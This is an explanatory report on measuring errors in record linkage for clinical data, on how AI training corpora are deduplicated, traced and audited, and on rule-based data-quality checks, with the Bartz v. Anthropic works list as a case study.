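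Analysts of England's hospital data had relied for years on an identifier called HESID without knowing its error rates. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues tested its rules on 166,406 admissions to 33 children's intensive care units between 2004 and 2014. HESID joins two records only if they have the same sex and birth date. They must also share an NHS number, or a local hospital number and postcode, or a postcode alone if the NHS numbers do not conflict. The team checked HESID's links against identifiers they treated as correct, which the units' audit network had assigned with the help of names and manual review.

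HESID falsely matched 176 of 77,810 records that had no true match (0.2%) and missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%). As a result, the readmission rate calculated with HESID was 51.2% instead of 53.2%, a relative underestimate of 3.8%. Three-quarters of the false matches involved a missing NHS number. Without that number, HESID can falsely match the records of same-sex twins.

Small choices in data cleaning changed the error rates considerably. When Hagger-Johnson and colleagues accepted only postcodes in a strict format, missed matches rose to 7.3% and false matches stayed at 0.2%. When they removed all spaces from postcodes, missed matches fell to 3.8% but false matches rose to 3.4%. An error rate therefore applies to the whole linkage procedure, including the cleaning, and may not hold after a seemingly minor change to it.

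The audit network's identifier also came from record linkage, so this gold standard probably contains some errors. The rates may not apply to other patients. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues expected more errors in the national hospital data, where staff record identifiers less carefully than in intensive care.

### Human review

Where no unique identifier exists, people can judge whether the records in a sample of pairs match. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* describes this approach in Indiana, where two reviewers judged each pair and a third settled disagreements, as in Barboi and colleagues' study. Reviewers practised on 200 records and received more training if they disagreed with the experts on over 20% of them. They then judged 15,000 to 16,500 pairs from each of four datasets.

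The first two reviewers disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for a link to the national death register, which is fairly complete but has few fields that reviewers could use to judge a match. One reviewer's judgements conflicted with a colleague's on 59% of the pairs from that dataset, possibly because the reviewer pressed the wrong button. This problem might have gone unnoticed if only one person had reviewed each pair.

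To see how much the disputed pairs mattered, the team rescored its matching program with all of them counted as non-matches, then with all of them counted as matches. Counting them as non-matches significantly lowered the program's positive predictive value in all four datasets, and counting them as matches significantly lowered its sensitivity in three. The program's links were the same throughout, so doubtful human judgements can change a program's measured accuracy.

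Reviewers are better at finding false matches than missed ones, because they can check every link in a sample, while a missed match may be one of billions of rejected pairs. The Indiana team sampled only pairs that shared a blocking value, so it could not find true matches that blocking had excluded. Doidge and colleagues say that reviewers do no better than software if they see only the same incomplete details, and recommend giving them extra information, such as the original handwritten records.

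### Known answers and impossible histories

Researchers sometimes know whether a group's records should match, even without a unique identifier. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that linked prisoners to a death register. The linkage missed 36 of 311 prisoners known to have died in custody, a sensitivity of about 88%. In another study, 1,046 women had a pregnancy that ended without a live birth, so their records should not have matched a birth around that time. The program still linked 124 of them to a birth. These women served as negative controls, people known to have no true match, who show how often a method makes false matches.

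Other errors appear only after linkage, when a patient's combined history is impossible. A study of English hospital records found people who had apparently been born twice, been admitted to hospital after they died, or been in hospitals in different parts of the country at the same time. Such histories often mean that the program has joined two people's records, though a wrong date can also cause them.

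Doidge and colleagues advise against simply deleting these records, because each impossible history suggests that there are other false matches whose histories happen to look normal. For example, if two living men's records are joined by mistake, nothing may look wrong. The visible errors can also show which patients are most at risk of a false match. In the English study, false matches were associated with premature birth and ethnic group.

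### Synthetic decoys

If a program gives each link a probability of being correct, adding up the probabilities that each link is wrong gives an estimate of the number of false matches. A hundred links at 79% each should include about 21 false ones. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and they often aren't.

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, propose a way to estimate false links without relying on the linkage program's own probabilities. They add records of invented people to the larger of two files and run the linkage as usual. Any link to an invented person is false. The method comes from protein research, where scientists mix decoy sequences with real ones to see how often their software identifies something that isn't there. Researchers who plant texts in AI training data use a related idea.

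The estimate is:

share of links that are false ≈ (linked decoys × real records in the larger file ÷ decoys added) ÷ links between real records

Suppose researchers add 20,000 decoys to a file of 200,000 real records. If the program links 300 decoys, it has probably also made about 3,000 false links to real records, because there are ten times as many real records as decoys. If it made 60,000 links between real records in total, about 5% of them are false.

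The estimate is unbiased under two conditions:

1. **The decoys resemble the real records that have no match in the other file.** If they are too unusual, the program will reject them easily and the estimate will be too low.
2. **Adding the decoys barely changes how the program links the real records.** Too many decoys make the task harder and can make the program more cautious.

To meet the first condition, Robach and colleagues use software that learns which combinations of details occur in the larger file and generates new records with the same patterns. This assumes that people with a match have much the same mix of details as people without one. To meet the second, they add decoys equal to 10% of the larger file, because the estimates varied too much with 5% or fewer. They also repeat the procedure and combine the results. In their tests, they repeated it ten times.

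In one simulation, Splink linked files of 100,000 and 200,000 records, and 28.4% of its links were false. The decoy estimate of this rate was 1.8 percentage points too high, while the estimate from Splink's own probabilities was 24.6 points too low, at about 4%.

Robach and colleagues also used real surveys from Italy and the United States that had identifiers for checking the results. The decoy estimates were off by about 15% of the true value on average. In the worst case they highlight, from northern Italy, about 7% of one program's links were false, but the method estimated about 17%. Estimates from the programs' own probabilities were off by 20% to 200%.

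This is accurate enough to show when a linkage is unusable. On the Italian data, the decoys indicated that 75% of fastLink's links were false at its default threshold and 65% at its strictest. For FlexRL, a program by some of the same researchers, the estimated share of false links fell from 39% to 18% when they raised the threshold.

No one can verify the first condition without knowing the true matches. An estimate above 100% would reveal a problem, but a smaller error would go unnoticed. In simulations where people with a match differed systematically from those without, the estimates were off by up to 20% of the true value. Robach and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly with programs trained on labelled examples, which can learn to recognise such differences.

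Decoys also don't measure missed matches. Robach and colleagues applied their method to a Dutch birth registry that researchers had long used to study siblings without being able to check the links. They estimated that at most 1% of the links were false. But the programs linked only about 65% of the records in the smaller file, and the decoys cannot show how many of the rest had a sibling's record that the programs missed. The sample also included only mothers who had complete records and belonged to the most common ethnic group, so the low error rate may not hold for other families.

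### Who the errors affect

Comparing linked people with unlinked people can show which people a linkage tends to miss. Doidge and colleagues cite an Australian study that linked mothers' hospital records to their babies'. It linked 99% of records, but stillbirths and premature births were over-represented among the rest. A study of infant deaths using only the linked records would therefore have left out some of the most relevant cases. The comparison is simplest when every record should have a match, as with mothers and babies. If some people have no record in the other file, being unlinked may not be an error.

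Errors in the English hospital data also varied by ethnic group. In the intensive care study, the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for white children, and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. The odds of a false match were 4.1 times as high for Black children and 3.2 times as high for Asian children, though these figures are based on only 82 patients with a false match.

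The same team (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) later examined HESID on the hospital data itself in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, using 417,259 admission records from 1998 to 2015. HESID missed 8.6% of true matches in 1998–2003 but only 0.4% in 2010–2015, as NHS numbers became more complete. People in deprived areas, ethnic minority patients, foreign patients and people with no fixed address had more missed matches. NHS numbers were also missing more often for the last three groups, which probably explains part of the difference.

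These errors barely affected the overall one-year readmission rate, which was 18.4% in HESID and 18.7% in the gold standard. They had a much larger effect on estimates of how readmission risk varied between groups. The estimated effect (a regression coefficient) was off by 9% for people in deprived areas, 13% for Black patients and 70% for people with no fixed address. An overall error rate that seems negligible can therefore hide a serious bias in the comparison a researcher wants to make.

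Adding a Fellegi–Sunter step to HESID's rules brought the overall rate to 18.7% and reduced the bias for nearly every group. These results may overstate the improvement, because the team built its gold standard with a similar method that also used details such as diagnoses and the patient's general practice.

Missed matches can also distort comparisons between hospitals. If a hospital records identifiers badly, some of its patients' return visits will look like first visits by other people. The hospital will appear to have fewer readmissions than one that keeps careful records, and so will appear to perform better.

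### What users learn about the errors

Users may learn little when a linkage method changes, as the switch to the Master Person Service shows. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink supplies researchers with general-practice records linked to hospital data, and first used the new service in its November 2024 release. In *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care*, Chan, Barnett and colleagues (2026) report that the share of eligible patients with hospital inpatient data rose from 75.7% to 81.0% in one of its two databases and from 72.1% to 79.0% in the other.

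These gains might mean fewer missed matches, but the Datalink changed its definition of an eligible patient at the same time, which could raise the percentage without adding any correct links. The reported figures do not include sensitivity or positive predictive value, so they cannot show whether the new service is more accurate.

Researchers who use linked data are poorly placed to find linkage errors themselves. *Approach to record linkage of primary care data* (Padmanabhan, Carty and colleagues, 2018) explains that the companies that run general practices' software send patients' identifiers to NHS Digital and the medical data, without identifiers, to the Datalink. This protects privacy, but it means that neither the people who link the records nor the researchers who study them can see both the identifiers and the medical data. For instance, a baby who dies on its first day may not yet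 have a name or NHS number, so its record is hard to link. The people linking the records may not realise that the unlinked babies include many who died.

Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues (2017), in *GUILD*, set out what each party should share so that users can allow for such errors:

| Who | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Data provider | Which people the data cover; how it handled opt-outs; how staff collected, updated and checked identifiers |
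| Data linker | Cleaning rules and matching method; the score or rule behind each link; how linked and unlinked people differ; error rates and how it estimated them |
| Analyst | How the analysis allowed for linkage errors, and whether other assumptions would change the results |

The score or rule behind each link is especially useful because it lets analysts drop the weakest links and see whether their conclusions change, without seeing anyone's name.

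GUILD is voluntary and sets no minimum standard. NHS England's *Quality Assurance Framework for Data Linkage* is also guidance, but it gives linkers a more structured way to assess their work. They begin with the questions in NHS England's *Triage*, which include what the linked data are for, how much harm an error could do and how many people should appear in both files. Data for treating patients need the most checking. Linkers then rate each part of the project red, amber or green. Under NHS England's *Overall considerations*, for example, a project is green for uncertainty only if the team recognises, manages and communicates it fully. Another criterion is whether the team identifies errors that fall unevenly across the population. Linkers mostly rate their own work, although the *Introduction to the Quality Assurance Framework for Data Linkage (QAFDL)* recommends that someone else review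 it.

Practice falls well short of this guidance. *Research using population-based administration data integrated with longitudinal data in child protection* reviewed 30 studies and found that only three described their linkage in enough detail. The median score was 93% for general quality but 23% for reporting on linkage. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP190 Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) concluded that information about linkage quality was not yet good enough for analysts to judge how linkage quality affected their work and what to do about it. Linaker, Maizey and colleagues, who are developing tools to help, write in *QUAIL* that linkers seldom adopt standard quality-assurance methods and are particularly weak at choosing sample sizes for estimating errors.

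A published error rate may not apply to a new set of records. HESID's rate of missed matches fell by a factor of about 20 in just over a decade and varied between groups of patients throughout that period. A matching method's output is therefore evidence only when its error rates are known for the population being matched. The same should apply to matching software used to audit a training corpus, though this is an inference from the clinical evidence.

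## Matching and deduplicating documents in training corpora

Developers already run matching software over their training corpora to remove duplicates. An auditor with access to a corpus could use the same software to look for a disputed book, count its copies, or check whether the developer removed duplicates. These programs mostly compare the text itself, because they have no patient names or birth dates to compare.

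### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. Identical documents always get the same code and different documents almost never do, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the codes. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used this step only to save time, since their later, far slower search for near-copies would also have found the exact copies.

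Exact hashing misses a match if a single character differs, and the same web page can yield different text depending on the software that extracts it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept menus and other clutter that a separate program left out. A newspaper that hashed its own copy of an article might therefore find no match in a corpus that contained the article.

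A suffix array finds repeated passages inside documents. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so identical passages end up next to each other. Developers use it to remove boilerplate. An auditor could use it to look up a page of a novel and find it inside a long blog post. Methods that compare whole documents would miss this because the page is a small part of the post.

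### MinHash

MinHash finds documents that are nearly the same. It defines similarity by the short runs of words that two documents share:

similarity = runs that appear in both documents ÷ runs that appear in either

Penedo and colleagues compared documents by their runs of five words when building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A 104-word text has 100 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 95 of their 105 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Changing five widely spaced words leaves 75 shared runs out of 125, a similarity of 0.60.

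Comparing every document's runs with every other document's would take far too long. MinHash instead reduces each document to a short list of numbers. With FineWeb's settings, it works as follows:

1. Apply a hash function to every run in the document and keep the smallest number that results.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, 112 in all.
3. Split the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

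Each run that appears in either document has the same chance of producing the smallest number, and the two documents get the same number only if that run appears in both. The chance that they agree on one number therefore equals their similarity, s. The chance that they agree on all eight numbers in a band is s⁸, which gives:

chance of catching the pair = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity | Chance that a given band agrees | Chance of catching the pair |
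|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 10.0% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 99.96% |

Penedo and colleagues aimed to detect pairs of documents that were at least 75% similar. Their settings miss 23% of pairs that are exactly 75% similar. In the example above, the program would almost certainly catch the copy with one changed word but would have only a 21% chance of catching the copy with five changed words.

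The 5% chance of linking a pair with a similarity of 0.5 can also cause many false matches if such pairs are common. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 20,000 with a similarity of 0.5. The program would link about 920 of the closer pairs and about 1,070 of the others, so more than half of its links would fall short of the 75% target. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this by calculating the actual similarity of MinHash's candidate pairs. This check removes false matches but cannot recover pairs that MinHash missed.

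An auditor can also use the formula to check a developer's figures. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports 40 bands of 20 numbers and a 92.5% chance of catching a pair with a similarity of 0.9. But those settings would give 99.4%, and 20 bands would give 92.5%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. With either number of bands, the program would catch at most 12% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, compared with 77% for FineWeb.

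### How this differs from linking patients

Banding serves as a form of blocking, because the program does not have to compare documents that share no band. Binette and Steorts describe locality-sensitive hashing, the family of techniques to which banding belongs, as blocking that can use all of a record's details instead of a few chosen fields. In patient linkage, blocking only selects pairs for closer comparison, for example with Fellegi–Sunter weights, whereas in FineWeb two documents that matched in even one band counted as duplicates.

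Grouping documents by chains of links can put two in the same group just because each resembles a third, as can happen with records in a patient index. FineWeb's program then keeps one document from the group at random, so it may remove a document that is not a close copy of the one it keeps.

Splitting a corpus into parts can cause far more missed matches. Ettinger and colleagues divided their documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash separately on each. If they assigned documents at random, about 97% of near-duplicate pairs were split between parts and never compared. Thousands of near-copies of a page would still be reduced to around 32, but if a page had only two copies, both would usually remain.

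*DataComp-LM* (2024) measured how many duplicates remained in several finished corpora by running MinHash on them again. A second run would have removed another 45% of the documents from the team's own recreation of the RefinedWeb corpus, which they had deduplicated in 16 parts. It would have removed none from the official version, so the team inferred that the original developers had deduplicated that version in one piece. Yet *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes deduplicating the web crawl in 100 parts. Outsiders may struggle to work out how developers removed duplicates from a corpus, even when it is published.

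*DataComp-LM* also found many near-copies in corpora deduplicated with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which text has already appeared. Two developers who truthfully say they deduplicated their data can therefore mean quite different things.

No similarity threshold is correct for every purpose, so anyone building a gold standard for documents has to define a duplicate first. A developer may want to count two press releases as duplicates if they differ only in the company's name, while a copyright owner may care about a single copied chapter.

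Once developers define duplicates by shared words, MinHash has an advantage over patient linkage, because a formula gives its sensitivity at each level of similarity without any known matches. The formula does not give the positive predictive value, which depends on how many pairs of documents there are at each level. Developers seem to measure this value rarely, if at all. They usually publish the number of documents removed, which includes documents removed by mistake, just as a hospital's match rate includes false matches.

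### What deduplication does to the model

Developers deduplicate mainly to get a better model, but more thorough deduplication does not always produce one. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of their data and compared them on eight standard tests. Deduplicating all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together cut the data from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but barely improved the scores.

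The team then looked at a 2013 snapshot that had lost 90% of its text. They trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because the team had worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so an old page survived only if it had no newer copy.

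Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, but it means FineWeb may contain the same page dozens of times, once for each snapshot it appeared in. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. However, the RefinedWeb team found that less aggressive MinHash settings removed fewer duplicates and made models worse.

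Some developers now treat the number of copies as useful information. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese that keeps one document from each group of near-copies and gives it a weight based on the group's size. The weight is capped for very large groups, which are often spam. Developers can use these weights to repeat documents during training, so counting the copies in the stored corpus would not show how often a model was trained on each one. The deduplication software can also keep every copy and label it with its group's number and size. An auditor could use these labels to check exactly which documents the software matched as duplicates.

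Which copy is kept also matters. The Japanese team kept the most recently crawled copy, which left less than 20% of the pages from around 2020. FineWeb's developers chose one at random. With either method, the kept copy may come from a site that republished an article without permission. A publisher that searched the corpus for its own web address would then not find the article, even though the text was there. Some patient indexes avoid a similar problem by keeping every version of a patient's details, and a developer could likewise keep the addresses of the copies it removes.

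### Matching by meaning

MinHash misses paraphrases and translations because they share few runs of words with the original. Embedding-based deduplication is meant to find them by comparing meaning. A neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then sorts the embeddings into clusters and, as with blocking in record linkage, compares documents only within each cluster. It removes those that are more similar than a chosen threshold.

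When a program compares documents by their embeddings, no simple formula gives the chance that it will detect a matching pair, because that depends on what the neural network has learned. The program may also remove documents that share a subject but are not copies, such as two reporters' accounts of one trial. An auditor looking for a translated novel could use embeddings to find candidates, but a person should compare the texts before calling them a match.

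### Tracing a model's answers to documents

OLMoTrace, a tracing tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for stretches of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and displays the documents that contain them. A match shows that the text is in the corpus, but not that the model learned it from any particular document, since the same words may appear in many others.

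Tracing a model's answer to its source documents is harder when the model paraphrases them. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) created a gold standard by writing 3,537 encyclopedia articles about nonexistent things and training nine open-weight models on them. They asked the models questions about the articles. For each answer, a tracing method had to list the ten documents most likely to be its source.

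To make the test realistic, the team added paraphrases of each article, which counted as correct, and decoys that shared its topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed to answer. They also disguised some of the questions, for instance by surrounding them with irrelevant text. They tested 11 existing methods, including MinHash and several based on embeddings. On average, the best of these listed a correct document 37.3% of the time. A new method that learned from labelled examples raised this to 52.2%.

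Even the better method missed the source nearly half the time, and the collection was tiny compared with a real corpus. Because the source was always in the collection, the test measured sensitivity but not how often a method would return plausible documents when the true source was missing. An auditor would need to know both before using a trace as evidence that a model had learned from a particular book.

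### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. If the training corpus contains the questions, a model may score well because it has memorized the answers, a problem called contamination. Checking for contamination means linking a small file of questions to a very large file of documents.

A common method is to search the corpus for long runs of words from each test question. This can miss reworded or translated questions, and it can give false alarms when a question quotes a famous passage that appears on many websites. Finding the passage alone matters less than finding the question with its answer, so a useful check would count the two cases separately.

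The clinical methods for measuring errors could also be applied to contamination searches, although this is an inference and not a published finding. Questions written after the corpus was finished could serve as negative controls, because any match to them must be a false alarm or a coincidence. An auditor could measure sensitivity by adding reworded questions to a copy of the corpus and counting how many the search finds. Without these figures, readers of a report of "no contamination found" cannot tell how much the search may have missed.

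### The works list in Bartz v. Anthropic

The closest real case to linking patients with a national register comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued Anthropic over about seven million files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. To settle, the two sides needed a list of the books covered. Books are easier to link than web pages because most have an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) and many are in the US Copyright Office's register.

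A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. The authors' lawyers describe how they found these books in *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025):

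1. **Find an ISBN.** Software looked for one in the text of the file. If there was none, it took the title and author from the pirate library's catalogue and looked for matching ISBNs in Bowker, the main industry database.
2. **Find the registration.** The software used Bowker's details for that ISBN to search the Copyright Office's records.
3. **Check the text.** It checked, for example, how often the title appeared in the file, whether the author's name appeared too, and whether the publication date was near a copyright symbol.
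4. **Merge duplicates.** Many records pointed to the same ISBN or registration, and merging them roughly halved the total.

The third step is especially useful because catalogue details can be wrong, and an ISBN in a file may belong to another book by the same publisher. Few patient linkages have an equivalent step, because the people who match the records often cannot see the medical data.

The court-authorised *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* gives approximate totals for the files and works, and Cader (2025), in *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape*, reports the length of the final list:

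| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | about 7 million |
| Duplicate files | about 3 million |
| Different works | about 4 million |
| Works in English | about 1.5 million |
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |

Anthropic had duplicates even though it had tried to avoid them. Its engineers compared the catalogues of the two libraries before the second download and took only the files that LibGen lacked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The court noted in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that Anthropic still had five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* across all its sources.

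Most of the works missing from the list did not qualify for it. About 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and few of those had a US registration. Other files were empty, corrupted or incomplete.

### Disputes over the list

The list's accuracy is hard to judge. Geman and Nelson had publishers check samples by hand and used their corrections to improve the software, but they do not report how many errors the publishers found. The lawyers' first list had about 465,000 works, nearly 4% fewer than the final one.

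At an earlier stage, the judge estimated that less than 1% of LibGen's catalogue entries were wrong, because users had posted only about one complaint for every 400 books. Complaints are weak evidence of the error rate, since they cover only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. Anthropic's expert declined to say whether the true rate was above 1%. Checking a random sample would have been more informative. If 300 entries chosen at random were all correct, we could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

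The experts also disagreed about matching the text. The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed splitting each book into sentences, dropping those with fewer than ten words, and hashing the rest. His program would then compare the hashes with those from Anthropic's files. It would also check whether the matching sentences were spread throughout a file or bunched together, since bunched matches might come from a different book that quoted the original. Anthropic's expert, Mohit Iyyer, found no false matches but said it was unclear how many matching sentences should be required. The judge was content to let a jury hear that argument.

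He refused to include a third collection, Books3, because the only catalogue details for its 196,640 files were in the filenames. Some filenames gave a title and author, but one was just "math". Even a title and author might fit several editions with separate copyrights. Fellegi and Sunter designed their method for incomplete details like these, but nobody seems to have tried it on Books3. It might have identified many of the books, although it could not have separated editions with the same details.

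Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, plus $3,000 for each work above 500,000. The final list had fewer than 500,000 works, so wrongly adding a book would have reduced the other claimants' shares without increasing Anthropic's payment. The owner of a book left off by mistake received no payment but kept the right to sue.

Several authors objected that their books were missing. One wrote in Literary Hub's *On Feeling Left Out of the Anthropic Settlement* that a book from March 2022 was in *The Atlantic*'s database of LibGen but not on the list. According to the notice, *The Atlantic* used LibGen's catalogue from 2025, whereas Anthropic took nothing from LibGen after July 2021. The book could therefore have qualified only through the other library, which Anthropic downloaded in 2022. Its absence from the list may be correct, but readers cannot confirm that from the list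 alone.

SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, told authors in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* that there was no process for adding books to the settlement's list or correcting data. In July 2026 the court rejected the objections in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, reasoning that owners of unlisted books had lost no rights. A fixed list made sense for a settlement, which needs a definite boundary, but an audit would need to determine how many qualifying books the list had missed.

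By April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. The claim rate suggests that most entries correspond to real books with identifiable owners. The claims do not confirm that Anthropic downloaded each book, because claimants could not have known that.

The linkage identified, with an unknown error rate, which books Anthropic had obtained, but the list does not show what Anthropic trained on. The company stated in the settlement that no part of the two libraries was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. Checking that statement would have required linking the books to the training corpora.

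### What a developer could report

The *Bartz* case shows that linkage by identifier can work on millions of documents when the identifiers are reliable. Fellegi–Sunter weights could help when the identifier is missing but the title, author, publisher and year are available. The weights are poorly suited to comparing the text itself, because they assume that pieces of evidence are independent, and neighbouring runs of words tend to agree or disagree together. MinHash and suffix arrays are better for comparing text.

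The clinical methods for measuring errors should transfer with little change. Reviewers can judge samples of pairs, and researchers can plant near-copies to see how many the software finds. No published audit of a training corpus seems to have combined these methods, so the following requests are an inference from both fields:

| What to report | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The definition of a duplicate, with the MinHash settings and the number of parts | Which near-copies the software was likely to miss |
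| Documents before and after each step | Where most of the data disappeared |
| The number and size of each group of near-copies | How widely repeated a document was before deduplication |
| The rule for choosing the surviving copy, and the addresses of the others | Whether a publisher's text remains under another site's address |
| The share of documents removed when the software runs again on the whole corpus | How many near-copies the original process left behind |
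| Two reviewers' judgements on a random sample of removed documents | How often the software removed something that was not a duplicate |
| The share of planted near-copies found, by type of change | Sensitivity to small edits, paraphrases and translations |
| How often each document appeared in training | Whether the developer repeated it after deduplication |

Developers could publish most of these figures without releasing any text. The group labels in *Fine PT-PT Web* and the document counts for Olmo 3 show that at least some are practical to produce. The reviewers' judgements would take more work, but a few hundred documents would be enough for a useful estimate. An auditor would still need access to the corpus to confirm the figures.

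## Rule-based data-quality checks in clinical databases and in text corpora

A collection can be free of duplicates and still contain wrong birth dates, empty fields or mislabelled documents. Health researchers mostly look for such faults by using software to check a whole database against simple rules, such as "nobody was born before 1850". A developer could run similar rules over a training corpus and report the results without showing anyone the text. The rules are good at finding accidental errors but much worse at finding faults that somebody has tried to hide.

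### The Kahn framework

Research networks used to describe data quality in different terms, which made their results hard to compare. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework for the Secondary Use* (Kahn, Callahan and colleagues, 2016) combined these terms into one framework with three categories. Conformance means values follow the required formats and rules. Completeness means values are present, whatever they are. Plausibility means values are believable.

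There are two ways to judge each category. Verification uses only the database and local knowledge about it, while validation uses an outside reference. Some examples:

| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Every provider number on a prescription is in the database's own list of providers | Every diagnosis code is in the published international list |
| Completeness | Few patients have a blank field for sex | The hospital's database has as many births as the civil register |
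| Plausibility | No visit ends before it starts | Diabetes is about as common as national figures suggest |

If a hospital lost all the records from one ward, the remaining records could pass every verification check. A comparison with the hospital's published admission figures would reveal the gap.

### How the OHDSI dashboard works

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is an international research collaboration whose members convert their health records to a common format, the OMOP Common Data Model. Every converted database has the same tables and fields and uses the same medical codes, so OHDSI's free Data Quality Dashboard can apply one general rule to many fields.

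One rule counts the records in which a given field is below a given minimum. Applied to year of birth with a minimum of 1850, it finds impossible birth years. Applied to the number of days a prescription covers with a minimum of zero, it finds prescriptions with negative durations. *Increasing trust in real-world evidence through evaluation of observational data quality* (Blacketer, Defalco and colleagues, 2021) describes how 20 such rules became 3,301 checks, of which 779 were for conformance, 396 for completeness and 2,126 for plausibility. By April 2024 there were 26 rules and over 4,000 checks, according to *Introduction to the OHDSI DataQualityDashboard* (Sadowski, 2024).

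Most checks produce a percentage of failures, and the software compares it with a threshold. Schuemie, Huser and Blacketer, in *Data Quality*, give sample results that include one from each category:

| Category | What the check counts | Share failing | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Entries in a table of drug ingredients whose code is not for an ingredient | 9% | 10% | Pass |
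| Completeness | Different local names for measurements that have no standard code | 99% | 30% | Fail |
| Plausibility | Prescriptions that end before they start | 2% | 5% | Pass |

The plausibility check calculates the percentage of prescriptions whose end date is earlier than their start date. A table passes if that percentage is within the limit someone chose, so it can pass despite containing errors. In a table of a million prescriptions, for example, a 2% rate passes even though 20,000 records must contain an error.

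The completeness check counts the distinct names that lack a standard code, and a companion check counts the records that use those names. Blacketer and colleagues give the example of 5,000 blood tests recorded as "WBC", "White Blood Cell" or "White BC", none of which has a standard code. The first check would report three names and the second 5,000 records. Comparing the two counts helps to explain why codes are missing. Many records but few names often means that staff entered a catch-all such as "unknown", while many of both may mean that the hospital uses a coding system the software doesn't recognise.

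Few of the Dashboard's rules compare the data with anything outside the database. OHDSI's documentation lists 25 types of check and classes four as validation. Even those four rely on the common format's specifications or on general medical knowledge, such as the fact that women do not get prostate cancer, rather than on a second dataset.

OHDSI's *DataQualityDashboard* also requires the owner to complete a table with the name of the database, who holds it, when the source data became available and where to find documentation. None of the listed checks verifies these provenance claims.

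### Who sets the thresholds

Sadowski divides the checks into three groups. Fatal checks always have a threshold of zero. Checks of the common format's conventions should too, though owners may need to relax the threshold in practice. For checks that describe the data, the threshold depends on the source and on what researchers want to study.

Database owners can change the Data Quality Dashboard's default thresholds, and OHDSI's *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them* describes a field where they can explain why. In a European network of health databases, owners used the defaults for their first run and adjusted them later. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* reports that they ran the Dashboard a median of three times.

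Adjusting thresholds is often reasonable. A children's hospital's database should not fail a check because few of its patients have high blood pressure. But an owner can also adjust thresholds to turn a failure into a pass without correcting any records. Deleting the failing records can have the same effect, and Blacketer and colleagues point out that the Dashboard can no longer detect them afterward. Anyone relying on the results should therefore ask for the percentages, any changes to the thresholds and the number of deleted records, as well as the list of passes.

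Each data holder typically runs the Dashboard on its own system, according to *Privacy-preserving data quality assessment for federated health data networks*. This protects patients' privacy, but outsiders have to trust that the holder ran the checks properly.

Cosmos, a research database that pools records from organisations using Epic's medical software, has a stricter arrangement. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* explains that Epic works with each organisation to compare its data with community-wide standards, and makes the data available only after they meet the thresholds. Epic reassesses the data every quarter. An auditor of a training corpus would do better to set its own thresholds than to accept the developer's.

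### Results in practice

*An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (Marteau, Hornback and colleagues, 2025) describes how Shriners Children's, a system with more than 22 hospitals across North America, used a version of the Dashboard to evaluate an upgrade of its research database. The researchers rewrote part of the software because the original needed a version of Java that the hospitals' computing system did not support, and they confirmed that the rewritten software gave the same results.

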